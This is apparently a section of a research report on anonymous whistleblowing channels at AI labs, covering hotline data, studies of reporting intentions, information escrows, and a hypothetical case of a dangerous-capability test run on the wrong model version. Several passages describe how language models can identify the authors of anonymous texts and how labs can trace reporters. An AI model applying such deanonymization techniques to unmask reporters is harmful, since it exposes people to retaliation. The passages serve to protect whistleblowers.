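The garment workers described real experiences, but they did so because an interviewer called and asked. A reporting channel depends on people coming forward without being asked, and most experiments on the decision to come forward use imagined cases.

In *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts* (2007), Kaplan and Schultz gave 90 evening MBA students three stories about misconduct at a company. They randomly assigned each student to one of two versions of the company. In one, employees could report a problem to management or to the internal audit department, but had to give their names. The other added an anonymous hotline run by an outside firm. The students rated how likely they would be to use each available route, from 1 to 7. The analysis covers the 73 students who correctly remembered who supervised the audit department.

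| Imagined case | Telling management, no hotline available | Telling management, hotline available | Using the hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your boss admits counting sales in the wrong period to meet a target | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Your boss appears to be stealing through fake suppliers | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| A consultant privately calls test results terrible, then tells you they are great | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.6 |

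In the two fraud cases, the hotline lowered the students' willingness to go to management by about a point, and also made them less willing to go to internal audit. This is evidence that, as described earlier, a hotline diverts some people who would otherwise have reported by name.

Kaplan and Schultz go further and conclude that adding the hotline lowered reporting intentions across all channels, because the hotline's scores (4.6 and 5.1) were lower than management's scores when there was no hotline (5.1 and 5.6). This doesn't follow, because the students rated each route separately and the researchers never asked how likely they would be to report the problem to anyone at all. A student who was certain to report the theft but hadn't decided how might have given both management and the hotline a 4. The total number of reports could have gone up even though the score for every route was lower.

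The consultant case looks most like a problem at an AI lab, since it involves a test result that someone may be misrepresenting. It is also the case in which the students were least interested in anonymity. They were very willing to tell a manager and mostly unwilling to use the hotline. Perhaps people prefer to talk to someone they know when the evidence is ambiguous (the employee has only overheard a conversation). But the suspect in this case was also an outside consultant, whereas in the fraud cases it was the employee's own boss. The students rated the trouble and risk of openly reporting the consultant at 5.0 out of 9, compared with about 7.5 for reporting a boss. The experiment can't separate the effect of ambiguous evidence from the effect of lower risk.

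It is also hard to know how much these differences would matter in practice. Kaplan and Schultz acknowledge that emotions such as fear and anger probably play a smaller part in an imagined case, so the experiment may understate a hotline's appeal to someone who is afraid of their boss. But Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found weaker links with actual reporting than with intentions to report, so a hotline might affect real reports less than it affects questionnaire ratings. The experiment gives good reason to take diversion seriously, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much to expect, because it involved only 73 business students and no real decisions.

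### Figures from hotlines and fraud cases

There is a great deal of data on real reporting channels, but most of it is published by organizations with a commercial interest in them. The largest set comes from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and report-management software. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 to 4,052 organizations, all NAVEX customers. Morrison (2026), in *Benchmarking*, notes that the sample includes only organizations that received at least ten reports that year.

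In the median organization, 55% of reports were anonymous. The figure has stayed between 54% and 56% since 2022, but it was above 60% in some earlier years of the series, which begins in 2009. Other providers describe a rise. Safecall (2026) reports that 56% of its cases are anonymous and that anonymous reporting has increased by 9% since 2019. According to an article from the law firm Littler, a third provider, Ethico, saw a 5% drop in the number of people who gave their names, the largest one-year reversal it had recorded. These companies have different customers, so their trends may differ.

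The 55% figure is a median across organizations, not the share of all reports that are anonymous, so a company with ten reports counts as much as one with ten thousand. NAVEX also gives the anonymous share for each of 24 types of problem, and each type's share of all reports. Combining these suggests that only about 28% of all reports were anonymous. This is lower than the median partly because larger organizations tend to have lower anonymous shares.

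The anonymous share also depends heavily on how people report. In the median organization, 71% of web reports and 50% of telephone hotline reports were anonymous, compared with 3% of reports made in other ways. A company can therefore raise its anonymous share by promoting its web form, or lower it by logging what employees tell their managers, without anyone becoming more or less willing to speak up.

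These figures can't show how many reports anonymity adds. Like the SEC's award figures, they leave out everyone who stayed silent, and a hotline provider can't tell which anonymous reporters would have given their names if required to. If 55% of reports are anonymous, anonymity could be responsible for anywhere from almost none of the reports to more than half, depending on how many of those reporters would otherwise have given their names. A rising anonymous share could mean either that employees who were too afraid to report have started to trust the hotline or that employees who used to give their names are now afraid to.

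The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about frauds they have investigated, so its data cover only frauds that somebody found. According to ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), tips uncovered 43% of 2,402 frauds, and internal audits came second at 15%. The share uncovered by tips was 42% in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022). This is good evidence that people who know about a fraud are an important source of information about it, even in organizations that have auditors and financial controls.

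The ACFE data are a much weaker argument for anonymity. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, but only 14% of all tips were anonymous, so anonymous tips uncovered roughly 6% of the frauds. When whistleblowers went to a person instead of using a formal mechanism, they most often chose their direct supervisor (32%). ACFE also found that the median loss was $100,000 at organizations with formal reporting mechanisms and $150,000 at those without. But organizations that set up these mechanisms probably have better financial controls in other respects, and the mechanisms receive named reports as well as anonymous ones.

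ACFE certifies fraud investigators and encourages them to use its findings to "sell fraud prevention to management and clients". The sample is a bigger problem, because ACFE's members can describe only frauds that came to light. The 43% figure therefore doesn't show how often someone who knew about a fraud reported it.

To measure how anonymity affects real reports, researchers would have to introduce it in some workplaces and not in others. Experiments on whole workplaces are feasible. Evidence for Action's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being* describes a study with the Amader Kotha helpline in Bangladesh. Three of the economists behind the garment-factory experiment designed it to randomly assign entire factories and survey their workers repeatedly over a year.

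### How far this applies to AI safety

Harassment and fraud are mostly clear wrongs. A worker knows whether her supervisor hit her, and an accountant whose boss has admitted to moving sales between quarters knows the books are wrong. Similarly, a researcher who finds out that the lab skipped a required safety test has a fact to disclose. Someone may resent the disclosure, and fear may well be the main obstacle to making it. For rule breaches like this, the garment-factory experiment gives a lab good reason to expect that some staff are withholding information they would share if it couldn't be traced to them.

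The size of the effect may differ in AI research organizations. The Bangladeshi workers had little legal recourse and risked losing their livelihoods, whereas AI researchers may worry more about their standing among colleagues. Nobody has tested how much a garbled or anonymous channel helps with that concern.

People may need anonymity less often when they report hazards. In the NAVEX data, 18% of reports about product quality and safety were anonymous, as were 7% of reports about imminent threats to people, animals or property, compared with 41% of harassment reports. Perhaps people are more willing to give their names when warning about a danger than when accusing a colleague. An AI evaluator who reports an alarming result might feel the same way, at least until the warning threatens a release date and looks like criticism of whoever set it.

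These studies offer very little guidance on judgement disputes, in which there is usually no hidden fact to reveal. A garbled survey could still help executives learn how many of a model's testers privately think it isn't ready. If only one person objected in the meeting, learning that 40% of the testers have doubts could change the decision. But the method has been shown to work on questions about what a supervisor did, and researchers would need to test whether it also draws out honest opinions about risk.

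## Keeping a reporter unidentifiable in a small research team

In a small team, an anonymous report may still reveal who wrote it, because only a few people could have known what it describes. The garment-factory survey protected workers by mixing false answers with true ones, but adding false details to an account of a failed safety test would ruin it.

Suppose a lab with 400 staff receives an anonymous report about a project that only 12 of them know about. The report describes a meeting that 4 of the 12 attended. If nothing else distinguishes those four, a manager could reasonably assign each a 25% probability of being the reporter. If one of them is six times as likely as each of the others to use the report's wording, the probability for that person rises to 6/(6+1+1+1), or 67%.

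| What the manager can work out | Possible authors | Suspicion of the likeliest author |
|---|---|---|
| The author works at the lab | 400 | 0.25% |
| The author knows the project | 12 | 8% |
| The author was at the meeting | 4 | 25% |
| The wording resembles one person's | 4 | 67% |

The calculation assumes that none of the four told anyone else about the meeting. It also leaves a one-in-three chance that the main suspect didn't make the report, but a manager can keep someone off the next interesting project without proof.

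The manager's level of suspicion can determine whether an employee reports. In the earlier example, an employee stayed silent when a named report carried a 0.15 chance of harm. If that chance falls in proportion to the manager's suspicion, it is about 0.04 at 25% suspicion, which is low enough for the employee to report. At 67% suspicion it is 0.10, and the employee stays silent.

### What gives reporters away

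EthicsPoint, a hotline platform owned by NAVEX, warns users that they can accidentally identify themselves in the body of a report with phrases such as "In my 33 years…". At a lab, the date of a test run or an exact failure rate could also identify the reporter.

People who have already raised a concern openly are even easier to identify. If the main suspect in the example had also objected at the meeting, and this multiplied the odds that they were the author by five, the probability would rise from 67% to 91% (assuming the two clues are independent). This is especially a problem in judgement disputes, where everyone may know who the one dissenter is. An employee could protect their anonymity by keeping quiet in the meeting, but then the lab would lose an open objection.

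Access records show who opened a document, or who could have. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* reports, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's security team looks for the sources of press leaks by giving the published article to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. The system reportedly lists who had access to files or conversations containing the same information. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The same search would work on a safety report, so a lab that promises not to unmask reporters also has to control who can use such tools.

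According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also restricted which staff can see sensitive projects, to stop rivals from copying its models. This is sensible security, but it makes anonymous reporters easier to identify. If 5 people know about a project instead of 12, each has a 20% chance of having written an anonymous report about it, rather than 8%, before any other evidence is considered.

Work devices and networks leave traces too. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Trapp describes whistleblowing software built at Harvard and explains that a company can generally see which websites people visit on its network. Encryption may hide what someone typed into a hotline's website, but if only one member of the team visited it shortly before the report arrived, the timing may be enough to identify the reporter.

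### How well language models recognize a writer

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name the author of a single text, with no web access or writing samples, in *Frontier models need only one text*. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or who wrote each one, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000, giving it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

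Peer reviews are a good stand-in for safety reports, since both are technical criticism by researchers. But Fable 5.2's success at identifying writers depended heavily on how familiar they were to the model. It identified the writers of 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and none by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. A well-published senior researcher is therefore much easier to identify this way than a junior evaluator. The lab does have the junior evaluator's internal messages, though, and Desai and colleagues did not test how well a model could identify a writer when given samples of each suspect's writing.

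A manager who already suspects a few people can identify a reporter more easily than one starting from scratch. In a similar task with research papers, language models picked the right author from a set of candidates 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers (Gloire and Mitra, 2026, *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*).

Models use content as well as style to identify authors. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords about each of 34 recent papers' topics and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time with the keywords and 53% of the time with the title and abstract. When it read the full text and named the likely author, it was right 76% of the time.

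*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) relied almost entirely on content to identify people. The researchers gave an AI agent with web access partly redacted interviews in which 33 scientists had discussed their research. The agent appears to have identified 9 of them correctly and 2 wrongly, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. A skilled investigator could have followed the same clues, but the agent cost only $1 to $4 per person in their experiments.

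A reporter can ask an AI model to disguise their style. When Desai and colleagues did this with a set of privately contributed peer reviews, two models' accuracy at identifying the reviewers fell from about 41% to about 15%. Rewriting helped much less with research papers, where Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, had a model work out which features of a news article pointed to its author and used that analysis to guide the rewriting, which made the author harder to identify. A lab employee who rewrites a report through a work account could leave the original in the employer's logs.

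### Outside platforms and personal devices

An outside platform keeps the report off the employer's own servers. EthicsPoint strips internet addresses from the reports it receives, and Dartmouth College tells its staff that its contract forbids EthicsPoint from trying to identify reporters. Dartmouth still suggests that anyone who remains worried should report from off campus. Using an outside platform also means trusting another company, whose staff probably won't know enough about AI to ask a useful follow-up question.

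Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech and AI workers free legal advice, tells them to contact it from a personal computer or phone. This avoids the employer's monitoring software, but an evaluator who wants to attach a log file as evidence has to copy it from a work machine, which may leave a record and break a secrecy agreement.

The recipient also can't easily tell whether the message came from an employee or a prankster. Trapp describes a prototype that addresses this. The software generates a random grocery list, and the employee emails it from their work address to their personal one. The company's mail server automatically adds a cryptographic signature. The employee uploads the signed message to the software, which checks it and issues a credential showing that the holder has a work address at that company. In the example, the credential would show that the message came from one of the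 400 without narrowing it down further. However, an employer that knew about the method could search its outgoing mail for odd grocery lists.

Neither an outside platform nor a personal device hides what the report is about.

### Taking out the detail

The University of Arizona advises anonymous reporters to give detailed accounts so that it can assess the problem, while EthicsPoint advises them to leave out anything that could identify them. Both pieces of advice are sound, but the technical detail that makes an AI safety report useful often identifies its author. A reporter who writes only that the new model's safeguards are weaker than executives think could be anyone at the lab, but an investigator could do little with the claim. If the reporter adds that the safeguards failed on 9 of 20 requests in Tuesday's test, an engineer can check the claim within the hour, but perhaps only four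 people saw the result.

An intermediary can remove some details before passing on a report. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that removing explicit identifiers such as names often isn't enough, because subtler details can still point to a person. Differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness, reduced the risk but made the text much less useful.

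AIWI accepts this loss of detail in its Third Opinion service. Insiders at AI labs send questions anonymously, and AIWI finds independent experts to answer them. *Launching Third Opinion*, the announcement of the service, says that questions should contain nothing confidential and nothing that would identify the asker or their employer. An evaluator could learn whether experts would find a certain kind of result alarming, but not whether their own result came from a bug, and the lab would still not have heard about the problem.

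### Group reports and escrows

Reporting as a group makes a concern harder to dismiss, but it doesn't necessarily make the reporters harder to identify. If two of the four people at a meeting write a joint report and say so, someone guessing at random among the four has a 50% chance of picking a reporter, compared with 25% if only one person had reported. Group reporting protects people mostly because it is harder to discredit or punish several people at once. Each member also has to trust the others to keep quiet, and someone has to approach the others first.

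The nonprofit Psst tries to connect workers who have separately raised similar concerns, so that none of them has to approach the others first. Psst's own staff did the matching, with lawyers involved at every step, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025).

In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed a more formal version for reporting sexual harassment at universities. A victim deposits a complaint with a trusted agent, who forwards it only if someone else files a complaint against the same person, so nobody has to accuse a harasser alone. Investigators also have less reason to suspect that the second complaint copied the first, because the second person didn't know the first complaint existed.

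Ayres and Unkovic simulated how an escrow would affect the chance of an investigation. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain directly if there were no escrow. They also assumed that, with an escrow, 5% of those victims would use it instead, as would 15% of those who would otherwise have stayed silent.

| Students harassed by the same professor | Chance of an investigation, no escrow | Chance with escrow | Deposits never released |
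|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 86% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 74% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% | 64% |

On average, escrow raised the chance of an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. The assumptions came from informally asking professors and students, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size. Escrow helps when most victims stay silent and most offenders have several victims. It does harm when there is only one victim, because a complaint that would have gone to the university stays in escrow. It also did slight harm in a version that assumed 70% of victims would have complained directly.

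Most real deposits have also gone unmatched. Callisto, a nonprofit, ran an escrow for reports of campus sexual assault. Its *2017-2018 Academic Year Report* states that 15% of the records entered that year had found a match, compared with 10% of those entered since 2015.

At a lab, an escrow would suit a complaint that a manager keeps pressing evaluators to soften their findings, because several people may have experienced this at different times and each account makes the others more believable. An escrow would work poorly for a warning that a model due for release in three weeks has a dangerous ability. There may be only one witness, and no second incident before the harm happens. If matching reports arrived at random, once every six months on average, the chance of getting one within the three weeks would be about 11%.

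Reports of hazards are also harder to match. The system Trapp describes compares reports by company and subject, such as fraud. Two evaluators who notice the same strange behaviour might file it under different subjects, and a category as broad as "safety" would match unrelated reports.

Stronger secrecy can make the delay worse. Trapp's prototype encrypts each report and splits it between independent servers, so no human can read it before a match. Jennifer Gibson, Psst's co-founder, told TIME she wanted to remove herself from the process in the same way. This secrecy protects depositors from a careless or dishonest administrator, but it also prevents anyone from noticing an urgent warning and calling its author. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors file a direct complaint at any time. A lab could also have the software ask every depositor whether the danger could become serious before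 a second report arrives, and refer those who say yes to a person.

### When a confidential intermediary does better

A confidential intermediary can see all the evidence and decide with the reporter what to pass on. The intermediary could tell the safety committee that they have examined a test log and that it shows a serious failure, without handing over the log. They could also request every recent test result for the project, so that the request doesn't reveal which run the reporter was concerned about. Aviation safety programmes use a related method, in which staff can speak to the reporter before removing the reporter's name.

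The earlier formula gives a rough test of when this is better than anonymity. As before, fixing the problem counts as a gain of 100, retaliation as a loss of 100, and the effort of reporting as a loss of 2. A named reporter has a 0.15 chance of retaliation, and this chance falls in proportion as suspicion falls. The probabilities that a report makes the difference are invented.

| Invented option | Chance that the report makes the difference | Suspicion of the reporter | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Decision |
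|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, with full detail | 0.10 | 67% | 10 | 12.0 | Stay silent |
| Anonymous, with only what all 12 know | 0.03 | 8% | 3 | 3.3 | Stay silent |
| Confidential, with the intermediary vouching for the short version | 0.08 | 17.5% | 8 | 4.6 | Report |

The last row assumes a 10% chance that the intermediary leaks the name. On these numbers, the employee would still report if that chance were as high as about 35%. An employee who thinks a leak is more likely than that, perhaps because the intermediary works for the executive who set the release date, would stay silent.

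The result depends mostly on how much less useful a report becomes when its author removes the detail. Someone who knows that the lab skipped a required test can name the test in one sentence, and an investigator can look for the missing result. If such a short report kept its 0.10 chance of making the difference, the anonymous route would be better than the confidential one. An intermediary is more useful when only a few people have seen the hazard, the evidence is complicated, and someone will need to ask questions about it.

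Reporters may find it easier to trust an intermediary outside the company. Psst's lawyers, for example, receive concerns under legal privilege, which protects confidential communication between lawyers and clients, whereas a lab's own lawyers represent the lab. But an outsider usually can't demand the lab's test results, while an internal ombudsman might be able to.

Offering both routes may also discourage people from giving their names. Ayres and Unkovic quote a 2010 Yale committee on sexual misconduct that recommended confidential reporting and decided against a website or hotline for anonymous reports because it worried that an explicit anonymous option would have this effect. Kaplan and Schultz had found the same kind of diversion in their two fraud cases.

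## Assessing and investigating an anonymous report

A confidential intermediary can phone the person who raised a concern, but someone who receives an anonymous report has only the text and perhaps a way to post questions that the author may never answer. The recipient still has to acknowledge the report, keep people with a conflict of interest away from it, judge its severity and urgency, find an expert, question the reporter, look for other evidence, reach a decision and reply. Anonymity makes some of these steps much harder and others only slightly harder.

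### From arrival to reply

JD Supra's *Improving the Investigation of Anonymously Reported Concerns* explains that many hotline platforms give the reporter a PIN and password for the case. The reporter has to log back in to see the company's first reply, which is often just a generic assurance that the company is investigating. A lab would do better to put its most important question in that first reply, because some reporters will look only once.

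Next, the recipient has to keep the report away from anyone it accuses and anyone whose decision it challenges. Shortly before a release, that could include most of a lab's senior staff. A named reporter can explain which managers are involved. Without that help, the recipient might unknowingly forward the report to the reporter's boss.

Sorting reports should be easier, because neither severity nor urgency depends on who wrote the report. Severity is how bad things would be if the report were true, and urgency is how soon it would be too late to act. Doubts about the source are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't justify putting unsigned reports at the back of the queue.

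The recipient of a report will often be a lawyer or compliance officer who can't judge a claim about a model evaluation, so they need an expert who had no part in the disputed decision. A lab may have few such experts. Because the report is anonymous, the recipient could even ask its author to assess it.

Anonymity probably hinders an investigation most when the investigator has questions for the reporter. A ten-minute call can clear up a vague sentence in a named report. In the median organization in NAVEX's data, reporters returned at least once to 31% of anonymous reports made in 2025, up from 26% the year before. An article on JD Supra advises companies to make sure anonymous reporters understand that they need to check back, especially in the first week. "How do you know?" is often the most useful question, but the answer may reveal who had access to the information.

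The investigator then looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the reporter, such as logs and documents. They should distinguish a report they have disproved from one they couldn't confirm or rule out, because an inconclusive result doesn't show that a model is safe. A reporter who never logs back in won't hear the result, and the lab can't check months later whether anyone has punished them. A short note to all staff, such as "we repeated a test after someone raised a concern", would at least reach the reporter.

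### How much recipients believe anonymous reports

One experiment that seems to answer this question is unusable. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described asking 83 experienced audit committee members (directors who oversee a company's accounts) to judge an allegation that executives had falsified financial reports. The allegation was either anonymous or not, and posed either a high or a low threat to the director's own reputation. The paper claimed that directors found anonymous allegations less credible and put fewer resources into investigating them.

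The journal retracted the paper in 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), James Hunton had generated the data and did not provide evidence that they were valid. His university had already found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies. His co-author, Jacob Rose, asked for the retraction. The paper gives no reason to believe the effects it claimed, though they could still be real.

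Guthrie (2008), in *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, ran a similar experiment with 94 heads and deputy heads of internal audit departments. They rated an anonymous report of false accounting as less credible than a named one, but did not allocate significantly fewer resources to investigating it. The participants' comments suggest that they deliberately set their doubts aside. Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), in *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, also found that participants, 79 in this case, rated the anonymous report as less credible. This paper appears to be the journal version of the same experiment, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

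The auditors also gave less credence to reports that implied their own departments had missed a weakness. This supports choosing an expert who didn't work on the disputed test.

Two-way communication may reduce investigators' doubts about anonymous whistleblowers. Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, asked investigators to evaluate simulated exchanges with whistleblowers. Anonymous whistleblowers seemed less credible than named ones when they could only send a report. When they could also answer questions, the difference was no longer statistically significant, although this doesn't prove that it disappeared. The investigators allocated similar resources to investigating anonymous and named reports.

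These experiments suggest that trained investigators trust anonymous reports less but investigate them anyway. They are weaker evidence of what a head of research at a lab would do, because that person has no professional duty to follow up every allegation and may have a launch to prepare. Allocating an imaginary budget is also much easier than taking engineers off a real project.

### What substantiation rates mean

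In the median organization in NAVEX's 2025 data, investigators found 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous reports to be wholly or partly true. The gap has been about this size for several years.

Part of the gap in substantiation rates comes from what people report. Anonymous reports are more often about problems that are hard to prove, such as discrimination (32% substantiated), and less often about problems such as data privacy (74%). If anonymous and named reports were equally likely to be substantiated within each of NAVEX's 24 types of problem, the different mix of problems would still produce rates of about 49% for anonymous reports and 53% for named ones. The comparison is rough because this calculation uses pooled figures, whereas the published rates of 34% and 50% are medians across organizations, but it suggests that the mix explains less than a third of the gap.

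The true gap may also be wider than it looks, because NAVEX excludes cases that investigators closed for "insufficient information". Anonymous reports seem likely to end that way more often, in which case the published rate omits many of the cases where anonymity most hindered investigators.

Anonymous reports can still be useful even if a smaller share of them is confirmed. Suppose a lab receives 20 named reports a year and confirms 10. It then opens an anonymous channel, receives 10 more reports from people who would otherwise have stayed silent, and confirms 34% of those. The share of all reports it confirms falls from 50% to about 45%, but it learns of roughly three more real problems.

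Some unconfirmed reports are true. Anonymous reports could be true as often as named ones and still have a 34% confirmation rate, if investigators could confirm true anonymous reports only about two-thirds as often as true named ones. This could happen if anonymous reports contained less detail for investigators to check.

The 34% substantiation rate for anonymous reports covers both reporters who came back to answer questions and those who never did. If those who returned had the same 50% rate as named reporters, the rest would have a rate of about 27%. This is only an illustration, and people who come back may have had better evidence from the start. The share who returned rose from 26% to 31%, but the substantiation rate for anonymous reports barely changed, so persuading more people to log back in may not help much by itself.

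Substantiation rates also depend on who measures them and how. The Australian corporate regulator ASIC (2025) surveyed 134 companies, which on average substantiated 24% of the reports that fell under the country's whistleblower law. Companies that averaged less than three weeks per investigation substantiated only 15%, compared with 26–33% for slower companies. This could mean they rushed, but there were only four such companies.

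### False and malicious reports

An unsubstantiated report may still be honest. In the median organization, half of named reports go unsubstantiated too. Figures on deliberately false reports would be hard to trust, because an investigator who doesn't know who wrote a report can rarely tell malice from a mistake.

There is some experimental evidence that unfounded reports do harm. In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018, *Whistleblower Protection*) found that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehaviour. But unfounded claims reduced prosecutors' incentive to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect the protection was meant to have. The experiment tested protection, not anonymity, but anonymity might have a similar effect, since it also makes a false report less risky for the person making it.

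Investigators would probably be mistaken to screen out rumours by accepting only first-hand accounts. Whistleblowers Blog describes an analysis of 13 years of data from a compliance software firm, by the business professors Kyle Welch and Stephen Stubben, in which second-hand reports were 47.7% more likely than first-hand ones to be substantiated. For example, if 30% of first-hand reports were substantiated, about 44% of second-hand ones would be. One possible reason is that first-hand reports include more personal grievances, which are harder to prove. A report from an engineer who heard from a colleague that a test went wrong may therefore be well worth taking seriously.

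Someone could still use a false report to delay a rival team's launch. A lab can limit this by letting a report trigger a quick check but not a delay on its own. The check can also start without accusing anyone. For example, an investigator can look in a file to see which model a test used, and if the answer is reassuring, nobody has to defend themselves.

### The case against anonymous channels

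James Detert, cited earlier on unspoken rules about speaking up, and Ethan Burris made a broader case against anonymous feedback in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. Ombuds Blog's *HBR Article Poses Questions for Ombuds* (2016) reproduces their three objections.

They argue first that staff will take an offer of anonymity to mean "It's not safe to share your views openly in this organization." This is plausible and consistent with Kaplan and Schultz's finding that a hotline made people less willing to approach management. ASIC also found that companies where at most a quarter of reports were anonymous received a median of 0.75 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.49 where more than three-quarters were. But these groups contained only 9 and 12 companies, and a healthy culture could produce both more reports and less need for anonymity. If speaking openly is unsafe at a company, closing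 the channel wouldn't make it safer. A lab can weaken the impression that it is unsafe by presenting the channel as a backup and visibly acting on what people say openly.

Detert and Burris's second objection is that anonymity can set off a hunt for the author. At one Fortune 500 company they studied, some bosses responded to negative feedback by demanding to know who had said it. Anonymity is not the only problem here, since a signed report would have identified the critic to the same boss immediately. But a hunt also endangers innocent colleagues, because the boss may settle on the wrong person. A lab should keep the report away from the boss it criticizes and punish attempts to unmask reporters.

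They put most weight on the third objection, that it is hard to fix a problem while protecting the person who raised it. Their example is an abusive manager. Investigators have to talk to the accuser, and if the complaint describes a specific incident, the manager can often tell who filed it. A two-way anonymous channel lets investigators question the reporter, but it doesn't stop the manager from guessing who it was, and most reporters never return to the channel. This objection has no complete reply for harassment complaints, but it is weaker when investigators can find the answer in the lab's own records.

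### A test on the wrong model version

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI lab believes that the team tested the wrong version of a model for biological-weapons capabilities. It is 10 a.m. on Wednesday, and the company will release the model at 10 a.m. on Friday. Repeating the test takes 24 hours.

The test log and the release plan both use the nickname "candidate" for the model. After the test finished on Monday, the training team moved that nickname to a newer version. The engineer knows this, but the investigator does not.

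If the engineer reports by name, the investigator calls at 11 a.m. to ask how the engineer knows, and the engineer tells them about the nickname. The investigator then compares the two model files' digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the files' contents, and confirms by 1 p.m. that the files differ. The team tests the right version and has a result by 1 p.m. on Thursday, 21 hours before the release.

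Now suppose the engineer sends an anonymous message saying only that the test used the wrong version. The investigator finds the same nickname in both records, sees nothing wrong, and posts a question. The engineer logs in at 8 p.m. on Thursday and explains, and an hour later the investigator confirms the mistake. A new result can't arrive until 9 p.m. on Friday, so an executive would have to postpone the release by at least 11 hours. If the engineer never logs in, the release will go ahead with an untested model.

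| Invented report | Mistake confirmed | New result | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Wednesday, 1 p.m. | Thursday, 1 p.m. | None, if the model passes |
| Anonymous, explains the nickname | Wednesday, 1 p.m. | Thursday, 1 p.m. | None, if the model passes |
| Anonymous, vague; reporter returns on Thursday | Thursday, 9 p.m. | Friday, 9 p.m. | Needs a delay of at least 11 hours |
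| Anonymous, vague; reporter never returns | Never | None | Model goes out untested |

The second row shows that the missing explanation causes the delay, not the missing name. But if only a few people knew that the nickname had moved, including the explanation could identify the engineer.

An investigator who knows where to look can establish without the reporter's help when the test ran, which file it loaded, whether anyone repeated it and who approved the result. The logs probably won't show whether someone noticed the mismatch and decided in conversation that it didn't matter. Finding out whether the newer version is more dangerous requires another test.

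The lab can test the version it plans to release, so the investigator doesn't need to prove that the engineer is right. If the test starts by 10 a.m. on Thursday, it will finish in time. A lab could require the team to run a repeat test whenever such a report is still unsettled at the last moment when one could finish in time. This would take some computing power and staff time, and whoever handles the report would need the authority to order a test, which a compliance officer may not have.

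Ordinary investigations are far too slow when a model is released within days of testing. The median case in NAVEX's data takes 28 days to close, and even reports of imminent threats take 16. The companies in ASIC's data took an average of 49 days. The median delay between an incident and the report adds another eight days. An engineer who waited that long after Monday's test would be reporting on a model that was already public.

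### Why a dispute about risk is different

In a variant of the example, the team did test the right version, and it scored just below the level at which the lab would require stronger safeguards. The engineer thinks the test was too easy and the margin too small, but the head of safety disagrees.

An investigator can still check facts such as whether the score is accurate, whether the head of safety saw the engineer's argument, and whether anyone left it out of the summary for executives. Leaving it out may be a rule breach, which the investigator can substantiate. But no record could confirm that the risk is too high, because two people can agree on every fact and on a 1% chance of serious misuse, and still disagree about whether 1% is acceptable.

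They may also disagree about the chance itself. Suppose that the engineer puts the risk of a serious incident in the first year at 3% and the head of safety puts it at 0.1%. An outsider initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the year passes without an incident, the outsider should lower the probability that the engineer was right from 50% to just 49.3%:

0.97 / (0.97 + 0.999) ≈ 0.493

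So even a year of experience would barely help to settle the matter, and an investigator has two days.

Closing such a report as "unsubstantiated" would misleadingly imply that someone checked the engineer's view and found it wrong. It would be better to give the argument to an expert who wasn't involved, have the person responsible for the release answer it in writing, and show both the argument and the answer to whoever can overrule that person. None of this requires the engineer's name. However, the expert may want to dispute the engineer's argument, and a disagreement about evidence usually takes several rounds, which is slow through a web form, especially if the engineer logs in once a day.

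## Managers, teams and named reporting

The main alternative to an anonymous channel is to make open disagreement so ordinary that staff rarely need to hide their names. Two researchers who disagree about a test can get through several rounds of argument in an hour by talking.

Anonymity helps mainly by making retaliation less likely, whereas a good manager can also make a report more likely to change something. In the earlier example, an employee with a 0.15 chance of suffering harm and a 0.10 chance of making the difference stayed silent. That employee would report by name if the chance of harm fell below 0.08 or the chance of making the difference rose above 0.17. Smaller improvements in both, to 0.10 and 0.13 respectively, would also be enough.

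### Teams that report more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found higher rates of drug errors in hospital units where staff gave their nurse manager better ratings for coaching (a correlation of 0.74). Edmondson had expected better-led units to have fewer errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by checking patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days, depending on the unit. The coaching ratings came from a separate staff survey, which 159 of 289 people answered.

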